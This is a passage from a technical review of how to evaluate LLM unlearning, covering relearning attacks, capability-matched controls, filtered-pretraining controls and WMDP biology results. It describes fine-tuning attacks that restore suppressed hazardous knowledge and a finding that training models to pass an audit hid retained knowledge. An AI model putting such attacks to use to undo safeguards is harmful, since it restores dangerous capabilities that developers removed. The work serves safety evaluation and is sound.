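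The results also depend on the probe. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual linear probe with a decoder that generates an answer from the activations at a given layer. They trained it on part of the forget set and tested it on the rest. After NPO, for example, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model gave 2004 as the year of a celebrity's party, but a decoder near the end of the network gave the correct year, 2005. The decoders also recovered information after RMU, which had looked robust under linear probes. Such a decoder has many weights and trains on forget-set answers, so some of its output may come from its own training. It therefore needs the same comparison with a never-trained model as any attack.

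Tests of activations can still help predict how a model will respond to an attack. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 unlearned models trained on TOFU. Their audit translates activations from the middle of a model into words and checks whether a forgotten author's name is among the top ten, even though the model doesn't output it. They then attacked a selection of the models by fine-tuning them on some of the forgotten authors, and tested them on others. Models with higher audit scores tended to recover in fewer steps, with a rank correlation of −0.70.

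The audit was much less useful for individual facts. Its AUROC for predicting which facts would return was between 0.50 and 0.56, close to chance. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route the model uses to retrieve many facts, so the audit measures how badly that route is blocked rather than whether a particular fact remains. A low score for one dangerous fact would therefore be very weak evidence that the fact was gone.

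They also trained models to lower their audit score during unlearning, on a scale where 0 matches a retrained model and 1 matches the original. The average score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten answers that returned under attack rose from 28% to 39%. A test therefore gives more reliable evidence if the developer has not trained the model to pass it.

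## Matching models on capability before comparing them

Two models may relearn at different speeds for reasons other than retained knowledge: their starting scores, general ability, related knowledge, damage from unlearning, or the attacker's settings. A capability-matched control is a comparison model chosen or adjusted to make these differences as small as possible.

### Different starting scores

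Suppose an unlearned model goes from 30% to 50% during an attack, while a never-trained model goes from 25% to 45%. Both gain 20 points. Suppose also that the original model scores 60% after the same attack, and that the evaluator treats this as the ceiling. The two models then had different amounts of *headroom*, or room to improve, and their shares of it are

20 ÷ (60 − 30) ≈ 0.67 and 20 ÷ (60 − 25) ≈ 0.57.

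The models tie on gain, but the unlearned model is ahead on share of headroom.

Evaluators should compare gains if the attack adds the same number of right answers whatever the model already knows, and the share of the gap closed if the attack closes a fixed fraction of it. If the attack closed two-thirds of the gap, it would have taken the never-trained model to about 48%, so the 45% that model actually reached would be slight evidence that it had less knowledge to draw on. Usually nobody knows which description of the attack is more accurate.

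The shares of headroom gained also depend on the ceiling. They would be 0.29 and 0.27, nearly a tie, with a ceiling of 100%, but 0.91 and 0.74 with a ceiling of 52%. Correcting for guessing doesn't change them, because it scales the gain and the headroom by the same factor.

Both adjustments can also hide retained knowledge. If the unlearned model's five extra points at the start come from facts that the unlearning method missed, subtracting the starting score discards those points, though the final scores, 50% and 45%, still include them. Reporting the starting scores, final scores, gains and shares together is therefore safest.

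Another option is to align the learning curves by counting from the point where the never-trained model reaches 30%. But by then that model has already trained on some of the attacker's text, so the two models are no longer both seeing it for the first time.

### A comparison that changed sign

*DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (Wu and Lim, 2026) reports a case where the choice of adjustment determines which model appears to relearn better. Wu and Lim fine-tuned language models to sort bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request, then made them unlearn four of those kinds. They trained each reference model from the same pretrained weights on only the other 73 kinds.

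The unlearning method was SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimisation. For the attack, Wu and Lim fine-tuned the unlearned model and the reference on 1, 5 or 20 examples of each forgotten kind. They tested both models on 160 new messages at several points over 25 steps, and averaged the probability of the right answer over the attack. They compared the models by this average, by the average minus the starting probability, and by that gain as a share of the headroom.

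The last three columns below give the unlearned model's lead over the reference, averaged over six runs.

| Model | Unlearned model's start | Reference's start | Lead in average probability | Lead in gain | Lead in share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

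For Qwen3.5-9B, the unlearned model is ahead of the reference on average probability, behind on gain over the starting probability, and ahead again on gain as a share of the maximum possible. In one run, the unlearned model averaged 0.898 and the reference 0.826. Subtracting the starting probabilities gives gains of 0.284 for the unlearned model and 0.349 for the reference. The unlearned model could have gained at most 0.386 and the reference 0.523, so their shares are 0.74 and 0.67.

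This result provides little evidence about relearning, since the unlearned model was already ahead before the attack. Counting steps to a threshold would have been even more misleading, because the unlearned model started above a probability of 0.5 and would have been counted as reaching it in zero steps.

Apertus-8B gives better evidence. Its unlearned version started below the reference but did better on all three measures. In every run, the unlearned version had passed 0.8 by the test at step 5, while the reference had not passed 0.8 until the test at step 10.

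### Controls for a general rise in the ability to learn

Unlearning might have made the Apertus model easier to change in general, which would also explain why it relearned quickly. To test this, Wu and Lim took a kind of request that the models had not unlearned, relabeled its examples as a different kind, and trained both models on them. If unlearning had made the model easier to change, it should also learn these new labels faster than the reference.

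For Apertus-8B, the unlearned model's lead in gain was 0.18 larger on the forgotten requests than on the swapped labels. The 95% interval was 0.14 to 0.22, or 0.08 to 0.27 after allowing for differences among the four kinds of forgotten request. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the difference was −0.02 and the interval included zero, so a general change in how the model learns could explain the unlearned model's small lead. Wu and Lim did not run this control on Qwen3.5-9B, where it was most needed.

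The control is an imperfect match because learning a swapped label requires the model to override a right answer it already learned. The new label also starts with a probability near zero. A model could be slow at this and still learn something new quickly. Teaching both models a new kind of request, with a similar starting probability, would be a closer comparison.

Wu and Lim also checked whether the models recovered individual training examples. Neither Apertus-8B nor Qwen3.5-0.8B showed a clearly larger advantage on deleted examples left out of the attack than on messages no model had seen. Apertus-8B therefore seems to have kept something about the forgotten kinds of request, but there is no sign that it kept the particular messages. Wu and Lim attacked only one trained version of each model, so it is unclear how much the result would vary with another training seed.

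### Choosing checkpoints that start level

An evaluator who compares models with the same starting score doesn't need to adjust for it. Xiao and colleagues did this to compare two unlearning methods. They had found that a model's activations on forget-set text vary mostly along a few dominant directions, which many texts share. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes activations along those directions, and fine-tuning easily reverses the change. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the remaining directions, or *minor components*.

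They added MCU to a strong existing combination of techniques and attacked both versions with Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts. On cybersecurity questions, the score rose 17.0 points without MCU (from 20.2% to 37.2%) and 5.7 points with it (from 25.9% to 31.6%), but the version with MCU started almost 6 points higher.

To remove this difference, they saved a copy of each model after every pass of unlearning until its loss on Wikipedia text reached a limit shared by all the models. They attacked each copy separately and compared a pair of copies with nearly equal scores on the forget set. The text loss below is relative to the original model's.

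| Questions | Method | Unlearning steps | Text loss | Score before attack | Held-out score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Without MCU | 96 | 1.0001 | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Cybersecurity | With MCU | 208 | 0.9991 | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology | Without MCU | 154 | 1.0007 | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology | With MCU | 231 | 1.0005 | 22.8% | 25.4% |

MCU still has the advantage after matching, but the apparent size of that advantage changes. On cybersecurity, the difference between the two gains fell from 11.3 points to 6.6 once the models started at the same level. The difference between the final scores was more stable, rising only from 5.6 points to 6.3.

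The held-out sets are small, with about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions (a fifth of 203 and 144). The differences in final score therefore amount to only about 2.6 and 1.2 questions. Xiao and colleagues score the probability that a model gives the right answer, which is less noisy than counting right answers, but the biology result in particular could easily be due to chance. Both models in each pair had originally learned the facts. The comparison suggests that MCU makes those facts harder to recover, but testing whether MCU removed them would require a model that was never trained on them.

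Models that match on one set of questions may not match on another. Wu and Lim chose three unlearned models because each had removed about as much probability from the forgotten answers as retraining would. The amount removed was between 0.94 and 1.01 times that of retraining on the messages used for matching, but 1.18, 1.61 and 1.93 times on new messages. Some of the original match was probably luck, so an evaluator should match models on one set of questions and check the match on another.

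Models with similar scores can also behave differently. In another of their comparisons, SimNPO removed 78% as much of this probability as retraining would, and RMU removed 72%. But SimNPO moved the model's full set of answer probabilities 56% of the way to the retrained reference's, while RMU moved them only 4%.

### Broken models can look successfully unlearned

An unlearning method can score well in a relearning attack by destroying the model's general capabilities. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, fine-tuned 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 50 documents from the forget set. Three of these models show how misleading the recovered score can be. The original model scored 69.8% on WMDP biology and 65.7% on general questions.

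| Method | Biology before attack | Biology after attack | General before attack | General after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 69.8% | 70.5% | 65.7% | 66.5% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 28.7% |

RMU was the only one of the three methods that suppressed the biology answers and left the model's general ability mostly intact, yet it looks worst when judged only by how many points the attack recovered. Gradient ascent, which left the model barely able to answer anything, looks best on that measure, and ATU, which had not made the model forget, comes a close second. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* reports a similar problem with SalUn, an image-classifier method that relearned slowly but performed poorly overall.

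A broken model may still contain the knowledge, as Deeb and Roger also found. When Ataee and Triantafillou applied gradient ascent to Zephyr-7B, its general accuracy also fell to about chance, but the same attack recovered an average of 16.5 points on biology and cybersecurity. They used one modest attack on every model, so a stronger one might have recovered something from the broken Llama model too.

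In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example using TOFU's invented authors. They measured *extraction strength*, which is high if a model can complete a memorised answer from a short beginning, and *utility*, a score for the model's other abilities. Gradient ascent left a Llama model of about a billion weights with a utility of 0.199, compared with 0.596 for a retrained reference. Fine-tuning it on retain data, which contained nothing about the forgotten authors, restored its utility to 0.598 and raised its extraction strength from 0.086 to 0.284.

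The retrained reference, a working model without the facts, still scored about 0.063 after the same fine-tuning, so the ability to write coherent answers can't explain a score of 0.284. The damage had concealed knowledge that was still in the weights. Without the reference, it would have been hard to tell recovered knowledge from ordinary repair of the model's general ability. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), for example, reports that relearning raised accuracy on the retain set as well as the forget set.

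Chen and colleagues also re-examined the link that Siddiqui and colleagues had found between resistance to relearning and distance in weight space. They excluded broken models because random noise also moves the weights a long way. Among language models that still worked, the correlation between distance and recovery was only −0.36, and it was −0.10 when they also excluded their own pruning method.

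### Matching on general ability

The simplest remedy is to exclude models that have lost too much capability. Wu and Lim rejected an unlearned model if its accuracy on material it was meant to retain had fallen by more than two percentage points. The cut-off is arbitrary, and two models just inside it can still differ in capability.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, bring models to the same level by mixing some of the original weights back in:

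mixed weights = (1 − a) · unlearned weights + a · original weights.

One way to match models is to increase the mixing weight *a* until the model does well enough on the material it was meant to keep. In one comparison, gradient ascent had removed more and negative preference optimisation had preserved more, so neither was clearly better. After mixing equalised what the models preserved, negative preference optimisation was better. *GRU* (2025) uses the same technique to compare methods at 85%, 90% and 95% of the original performance on retained material.

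Mixing in the original weights is a fair way to choose between methods that a developer might use, but it is a poor test for latent knowledge because those weights contain the facts the method was supposed to remove. If the mixed model relearns quickly, the mixing may have put the knowledge back. Choosing an earlier checkpoint or a gentler setting avoids this problem, but the results then apply to that version of the model and not the one a developer would release.

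Even a close match on both starting score and general ability may not be enough. Three of the models that Chen and colleagues tested happen to be almost identical on both measures. The figures are averaged over several forget-set sizes, and the post-attack figures are also averaged over three kinds of attack.

| Model | Extraction strength before | Utility before | Extraction strength after | Utility after |
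|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.498 | 0.320 | 0.598 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.126 | 0.487 | 0.248 | 0.583 |
| Selective pruning | 0.124 | 0.486 | 0.203 | 0.513 |
| Retrained reference | 0.064 | 0.596 | 0.072 | 0.591 |

Selective pruning, which deletes the neurons that matter more for the forget set than for other text, seems to have removed the most knowledge. But the pruned model also regained the least general ability, 0.027 compared with 0.100 for gradient difference. It may have recovered fewer of the forgotten answers because it had become worse at learning anything. An evaluator who compared general ability only before the attack would have missed this possibility.

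### Tuning the attack for each model

A learning rate that works well on one model may barely change another, or may ruin it. Ataee and Triantafillou used the same settings for every model, which shows what a fixed amount of effort achieves but can make a model look resistant when the settings suit it badly. Results from different papers are even harder to compare because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, attacks vary in their data, text length, batch size and other settings.

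The alternative is to search for good settings separately for each model. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tries three learning rates and reports the highest score on held-out forget-set facts, averaged over three runs. *TamperBench* (2026), which evaluates defences against fine-tuning, uses 40 trials to find the strongest attack on an undefended model, then searches again on each defended model.

A longer search raises the best measured score even if all the settings are equally good. Suppose each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 3 equally good settings will score about 2.5 points too high on average, and the best of 40 about 6.5 points too high. If an evaluator tried 40 settings on the unlearned model and 3 on the never-trained one, the longer search alone would make the unlearned model appear to relearn about 4 points more.

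Each model should get the same number of tuning trials. It also helps to choose the settings using one set of held-out facts and report the score on another. If the best learning rate for either model is at the edge of the range tested, the range is probably too narrow for that model.

### When matching removes part of the effect

Related knowledge is the hardest thing to match, and Wu and Lim show that it can matter a lot. Their retrained Qwen3.5-0.8B reference model had seen no examples of the forgotten kinds of request, yet it classified 21–32% of the deleted messages correctly. When they replaced the names of the answer options with meaningless codes and retrained the model, it classified none correctly.

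An evaluator can measure related knowledge separately. Ataee and Triantafillou use three groups of questions: the forget set, neighbouring subjects such as virology and computer security, and everything else. They also find that an attack can restore neighbouring knowledge. After Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU, accuracy on a small set of ordinary computer-security questions was 30%, and fine-tuning on the forget set restored it to the original 75%.

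Suppose an unlearned model scores 70% on ordinary virology and a model never trained on hazardous data scores 60%. After the same attack, they score 55% and 40% on hazardous questions. The evaluator then trains the second model on permitted textbooks until it also reaches 70% on ordinary virology, and repeats the attack. It now scores 48% on the hazardous questions, so the gap falls from 15 points to 7.

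One objection is that matching on capability removes part of what the comparison was supposed to measure. Papers about dangerous viruses also teach ordinary virology, so the model that was never trained on them may be worse at ordinary virology for that reason. Statisticians call ordinary virology ability a *mediator* in this case, because part of the effect of training on the papers acts through it. Adjusting for it removes that part of the effect.

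The objection is right if the evaluator wants to know how much the unlearned model helps an attacker. The extra virology helps too, so the full 15-point gap is the relevant one. But the 7-point gap is a better measure of whether the method removed particular facts, because general virology was never the target. An evaluator should report both gaps, and should also check the textbooks for the hazardous facts, since a control that learned some of them there could no longer stand in for a model that was never trained on them.

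This suggests matching models on properties that removing the forget set should barely affect. If the forget set is a small part of the training data, these include the models' size and design, the amount of training, and ability in unrelated subjects. Knowledge of the same field is not a safe choice, and neither is the starting score on the forget set, since a higher score may itself reflect retained knowledge. The rule is harder to apply when the forget set is large. In Lee and colleagues' language experiment, Korean made up half of the training text and could have affected almost anything the model learned.

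### A matched design

Yang and Yeung provide a good starting point. They continued the pretraining of small models on a mixture of Wikipedia text and two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep. Their reference model started from the same weights and had the same training, but without the facts to forget. It therefore had slightly less practice at learning invented facts, which an evaluator can correct by training it on other invented facts in place of the omitted ones.

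A full experiment might use four groups of 1,000 unrelated invented facts, all in the same format:

1. Train one copy of a pretrained model on groups A and B, and another on groups C and B, with the same order and number of repetitions. Group C gives the second copy equal practice, but it never learns group A.
2. Divide group A at random into 500 facts for the attacker, 200 for matching and tuning, and 300 for the final test.
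3. Unlearn all of group A in the first copy and save checkpoints along the way. Using the 200 matching facts, choose a checkpoint whose score is close to the never-trained copy's. Its scores on group B and on general questions should also be within about a point of that copy's.
4. Try the same ten learning rates on both copies, training each on the attacker's 500 facts. Choose the best rate for each copy using the 200 matching facts.
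5. Test both copies on the other 300 facts, and measure general ability again.
6. Starting again from the copies as they were before the attack, teach both of them group D, which neither has seen, to check that they learn new facts equally well.
7. Repeat the whole experiment from five random seeds, with new facts each time.

If no checkpoint matches on everything, the evaluator should report the remaining difference instead of mixing original weights back in. Testing the attack on a model known to be hiding group A would show whether the attack can find hidden facts. Running the same unlearning method on the never-trained copy would also help match the damage.

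With 300 four-choice questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 4 points, or 1.8 after averaging five independent repetitions, not counting extra variation from training. Suppose both copies start at 26%, and the attack raises the unlearned copy to 48% and the never-trained copy to 31%. If they also learn group D equally well and have the same general ability after the attack, the 17-point difference is strong evidence of latent knowledge. If the unlearned copy also learned group D much faster, the evaluator could not attribute the whole difference to latent knowledge.

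## Models pretrained on filtered data as never-trained controls

A never-trained control for hazardous knowledge must be pretrained without the documents that teach that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues published several such models along with an unfiltered one, so anyone can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, attack the result, and run the same attack on a filtered model. Few evaluators could afford to train such models themselves. Each model took about five days on 128 high-end GPUs, and the compute contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000.

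### A matched pair with 6.9 billion parameters

The models have the same design and 6.9 billion parameters each. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens from web pages, then on 50 billion more in a final stage that added scientific papers, Wikipedia and instruction-following examples.

The researchers built the filter by having a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers in the WMDP biology forget set, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The strong filter uses the two-keyword rule throughout, removing 8.42% of the web pages and 9.36% of the documents in the final stage. The weak filter treats the web pages the same way, but in the final stage it passes flagged documents to a trained classifier and removes only those the classifier also rejects, which were 4.96% of the documents in that stage.

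Filtering also reduces the amount of training text, particularly scientific text. To keep the total at 550 billion tokens, the researchers trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice. In the weakly filtered model's final training stage, they also replaced the dropped documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had passed, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. This replacement probably makes the weakly filtered model the better control. It scored 44.8% on MMLU, almost the same as the unfiltered model's 44.9%, while the strongly filtered model scored 43.2%.

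In a relearning attack, these models replace the retrained reference. O'Brien and colleagues' main attack made two passes over the WMDP biology forget set, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. None of the earlier studies they list went beyond 3,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this attack far longer than the unfiltered model did after circuit breaking. But both kinds of model could have learned some of the answers from the forget set during the attack.

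### Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles

O'Brien and colleagues then repeated the attack with the same settings but replaced the forget set with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their ability to answer the biology questions, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

The filtered models trained on the same WikiText articles as the circuit-broken models and gained nothing. The circuit-broken models' gains therefore can't be explained by answers in WikiText, even though Wikipedia has articles on viruses and bacteria, or by extra practice with English prose. These models must have recovered knowledge already in their weights. Earlier experiments with unrelated text, such as the five-sample attack by Łucki and colleagues, relied on the judgement that so little text could not contain the answers, whereas here the filtered models serve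 as a control.

The filtered models in this comparison are an imperfect control because they had not gone through circuit breaking. Circuit breaking can push a score below what a model without the knowledge would get from clues in the answer options. Undoing that damage would raise the score even if the model had no latent knowledge, so only a recovery above the filtered models' level is evidence of latent knowledge. A stricter control would be a filtered model that has also gone through circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues released such models and tested them against other attacks, so an evaluator could run this comparison with fairly little effort.

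The result also matters outside deliberate attacks, because organisations routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents and could remove this sort of safeguard without noticing.

### Separating knowledge from test-taking

Both filtered models scored lower on the WMDP biology questions than the 46% achievable by always choosing the longest answer. The strongly filtered model's 39.9% is therefore very weak evidence that it knew any of the answers, although the usual correction for guessing would imply that it knew about a fifth of them.

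To reduce this problem, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the answer options without the questions, and the models still chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. The researchers set aside the 405 questions that all three got right, which left 868. They also made a version of the test that hides the options from the model and compares the length-adjusted probabilities it gives to the text of each answer. This version uses the 1,076 questions that make sense without options.

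| Model | All questions | Set aside as guessable | Remaining 868 | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The strongly filtered model's accuracy drops to chance when the options are hidden, so most of its apparent knowledge on the other versions probably came from comparing the options.

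The unfiltered model leads the strongly filtered one by 8.5 points on the remaining 868 questions but by 24 points on the guessable ones. If the guessable questions measured only test-taking skill, the two models should have been much closer on them. Spotting the plausible option probably takes some knowledge of biology, which the three models that guessed well had. Excluding those questions therefore removes some of the measurement of real knowledge along with the shortcuts, so the 8.5-point lead may understate the difference in what the two models know.

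The filtered models might also have had less practice with multiple-choice tests, since the filter could have removed biology quizzes. To check, the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training data, after applying the blocklist. On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the weakly filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap went from 9.7 to 9.8 percentage points, so familiarity with the format doesn't explain it.

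The filtered models' lack of knowledge also doesn't seem to come from an inability to understand biology. They did well on a separate set of 1,000 questions when the prompt included the abstract of a paper that contained the answer, whereas a damaged model might have failed even with the abstract.

A filtered model whose score rises during an attack may have become better at guessing without learning the facts. In one experiment, the researchers added biology papers with deliberately false information to the filtered models' training, hoping to make the models' ignorance more durable, but the scores often rose. False papers should not teach right answers, and the researchers suspect that the biology vocabulary helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

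The published pair also makes partial removal fairly hard to measure. On the 868 questions, the model trained on the biology text scores about 9 points higher than the filtered models. If an unlearning method left half of that knowledge intact, a perfect attack would raise the unlearned model only 4 or 5 points above the control, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 64.6% on the same questions, so a filtered counterpart of a more knowledgeable model would be a more sensitive control.

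### A challenge to the speed comparison

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question the advantage of filtering. They rewrote the weights of the published models so that every answer stayed the same but each training step had a different effect. They then fine-tuned the models for 293 steps on some of the WMDP biology questions and tested them on others.

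| Model | Form of the weights | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | As published | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | As published | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter | Rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | Rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

With the published weights, the unfiltered model learns faster than the filtered one. Rewriting the filtered model's weights closes the gap on the training questions, and rewriting the unfiltered model's weights reverses it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that, after accounting for the form of the weights, filtering may give little or no protection against fine-tuning.

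The held-out questions matter more for latent knowledge. Even after rewriting, the filtered model scored 6 points lower on them than the published unfiltered model. With three runs and a standard deviation of about 5 points, that difference could be due to chance. Some of the filtered model's gain on held-out questions may also have come from learning to exploit clues in the answer options.

An evaluator should therefore not assume that a filtered model will learn slowly under every attack, and should look for the strongest attack on both the control and the unlearned model. This objection applies less to the Wikipedia result. Rewriting the weights can't add facts to them, so the circuit-broken models could not have recovered the answers unless the weights already contained the facts.

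### Three filters and three estimates of savings

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, show how much the choice of filter can matter. They tried to keep models from learning medicine while letting them learn biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and filtered the medical material in three ways. Document filtering drops whole pages. Loss masking leaves medical words in place but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal replaces the words with a placeholder.

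They also trained an unfiltered model and applied RMU to it. Then they fine-tuned every model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as the original unfiltered model did. Each model got the learning rate that worked fastest for it. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed 1.5 times fewer tokens than document filtering, 3 times fewer than loss masking and 13 times fewer than token removal. If each filtered model in turn supplies the time for first learning, the RMU model's savings are:

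| Never-trained control | Tokens needed, relative to the RMU model | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 33% |
| Loss masking | 3 | 67% |
| Token removal | 13 | 92% |

The RMU model relearned faster than all three controls even though it started with a much higher loss on medical text, about three times that of the token-removal model. Its loss fell steeply within a few steps. This is good evidence that the model retained latent knowledge, but the estimate of how much depends heavily on which control is used.

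The document-filtered model was still trained on a lot of medical text. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of the pages, but about 77% of all pages contained at least one medical word. The model could have learned enough from the unflagged pages to relearn quickly, which would make the RMU model's savings look small.

Token removal has the opposite problem. A model that has seen hardly any medical words must learn the vocabulary before it can learn the facts, so the 92% partly reflects general familiarity with medical language. Even the loss-masked model, which had medical words in its training input, listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes when asked how adults get botulism. A control with so little medical knowledge can show how much total effort an attacker saves, but not whether particular facts survived unlearning.

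The comparison is further complicated by damage from RMU, which the RMU model had to recover from before it could catch up. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) provide the missing control in *DETER*, a study of suppression during pretraining. They applied RMU to a model with about a billion parameters that had trained only on filtered text, so there was much less medical knowledge for RMU to hide. The filtered model with RMU needed 0.15 million tokens to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers, compared with 0.10 million for the filtered model without RMU.

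So RMU slowed relearning in a model with little knowledge to recover, while Rathi and Radford's RMU model relearned faster than any of the filtered models. What remained from its unfiltered training more than offset RMU's slowing effect, so savings of 33% are probably an underestimate. The two studies used different filters and model sizes, so their figures can't be combined into a better estimate.

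### Confining biology to a few neurons

*Selective gradient masking* is meant to achieve the effect of filtering without requiring developers to find every unwanted document. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested it by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model they trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden neurons for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

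This model read every biology article, so it is not a never-trained model. To judge whether the knowledge was gone, the researchers compared it with two models pretrained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They fine-tuned all the models on equal amounts of biology and other text until their loss on biology matched that of an unfiltered model.

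| Model | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, then RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The RMU model's savings are 85% with the weak filter as the control and 86% with the strict one, so the choice of control hardly matters for this model. Selective gradient masking gave no savings with the strict filter as the control.

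However, masking had also made the model slightly worse at general knowledge, which might have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, chosen to match the masked model's loss on general text. The masked model still needed about as many steps to relearn the biology as the weakly filtered one. But its biology loss fell faster at first, and the researchers think masking may have removed some of the biology only superficially.

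### Recovering text loss and recovering answers

The attacks in these studies required very different amounts of text, partly because "recovery" meant different things.

| Study | Filtered model | What had to recover | Tokens of target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion parameters | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | Loss on Wikipedia biology | 85–92 million |
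| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Right answers on WMDP biology | Still resistant at 305 million |

The filtered model in the first row became as good as the unfiltered model at predicting the next token in medical papers, but it almost certainly didn't learn all the medicine on the educational web. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, which is too short to teach that much.

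Most tokens in a paper belong to ordinary grammar, standard phrases, section headings and citations, which have little to do with the paper's facts and which a model can learn quickly. The unfiltered model had learned its medicine mostly from web pages, and it had not been fine-tuned on papers when its loss was measured as the target for the filtered models. A filtered model could therefore reach that loss by learning how papers are written.

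Suppose that 5% of the tokens in a paper depend on medical facts. With invented losses, the comparison might look like this:

| Model | Loss on ordinary tokens | Loss on factual tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 2.60 | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| Filtered, before the attack | 2.80 | 6.00 | 2.96 |
| Filtered, after a short attack | 2.45 | 5.80 | 2.62 |

The filtered model has caught up on average loss but has learned almost none of the facts.

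The result from Shilov and colleagues fits this explanation. Their unfiltered model had learned biology from the same kind of Wikipedia article used in the test, so the filtered models could not gain by learning a new style. Wikipedia's biology articles made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million, and the filtered models needed 85 to 92 million to catch up. However, batch size explains part of the contrast with the first row, because each of their training steps used 260,000 biology tokens, more than Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed for the entire attack.

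Text loss can also understate a model's knowledge. Rathi and Radford's RMU model had by far the highest loss on medical text before the attack, yet it recovered fastest. A high loss may mean only that unlearning has disrupted the model's writing on the subject.

For these reasons, a token budget based on text loss is a poor guide to how much text an attacker would need to get hazardous answers. Researchers use text loss with small models because these models often score close to chance on hard questions. A reasonable compromise is to show the model a question and measure its loss only on the text of the right answer. Glarou and Jaggi report this measure for medical exam questions alongside the loss on papers. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small for WMDP and that loss may not reflect what a model can do.

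### What filters miss

A filtered model is a never-trained control only to the extent that the filter worked. On a labelled test set, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the target documents. At that rate, if a fact appeared in 500 target documents, about ten would get through, while a fact that appeared in only one or two would probably be removed entirely. The control may therefore still have learned the most widely repeated facts.

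The true share could be lower than 98% because the labelled examples were mostly scientific papers. The researchers added versions rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, but a forum post or news story may state the same fact in plainer words. The filter also keeps any document that contains only one term from the list.

Related text can teach a model part of the subject too. Shilov and colleagues estimate that an unfiltered model could match their weakly filtered model's biology loss with about 5% of the training compute. The filtered model learned that much biology, at least as measured by loss, without training on any article labelled as biology. Rosati and colleagues point out that leaving out documents ensures that the weights contain no information about those particular documents, but other text can still support the same ability.

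Filtering during only part of pretraining produces a much poorer control. Rathi and Radford found that loss masking was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training than when it began at the start, measured by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. They also found that small increases in labelling errors made filtering considerably less effective.

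Selective gradient masking may handle missed documents better than ordinary filtering, where every missed token trains the model in full. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish, but left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After removal, the model's loss on Spanish was the same as if it had trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. The real leakage could be greater, because they did not apply their usual correction for artificially high losses in this measurement.

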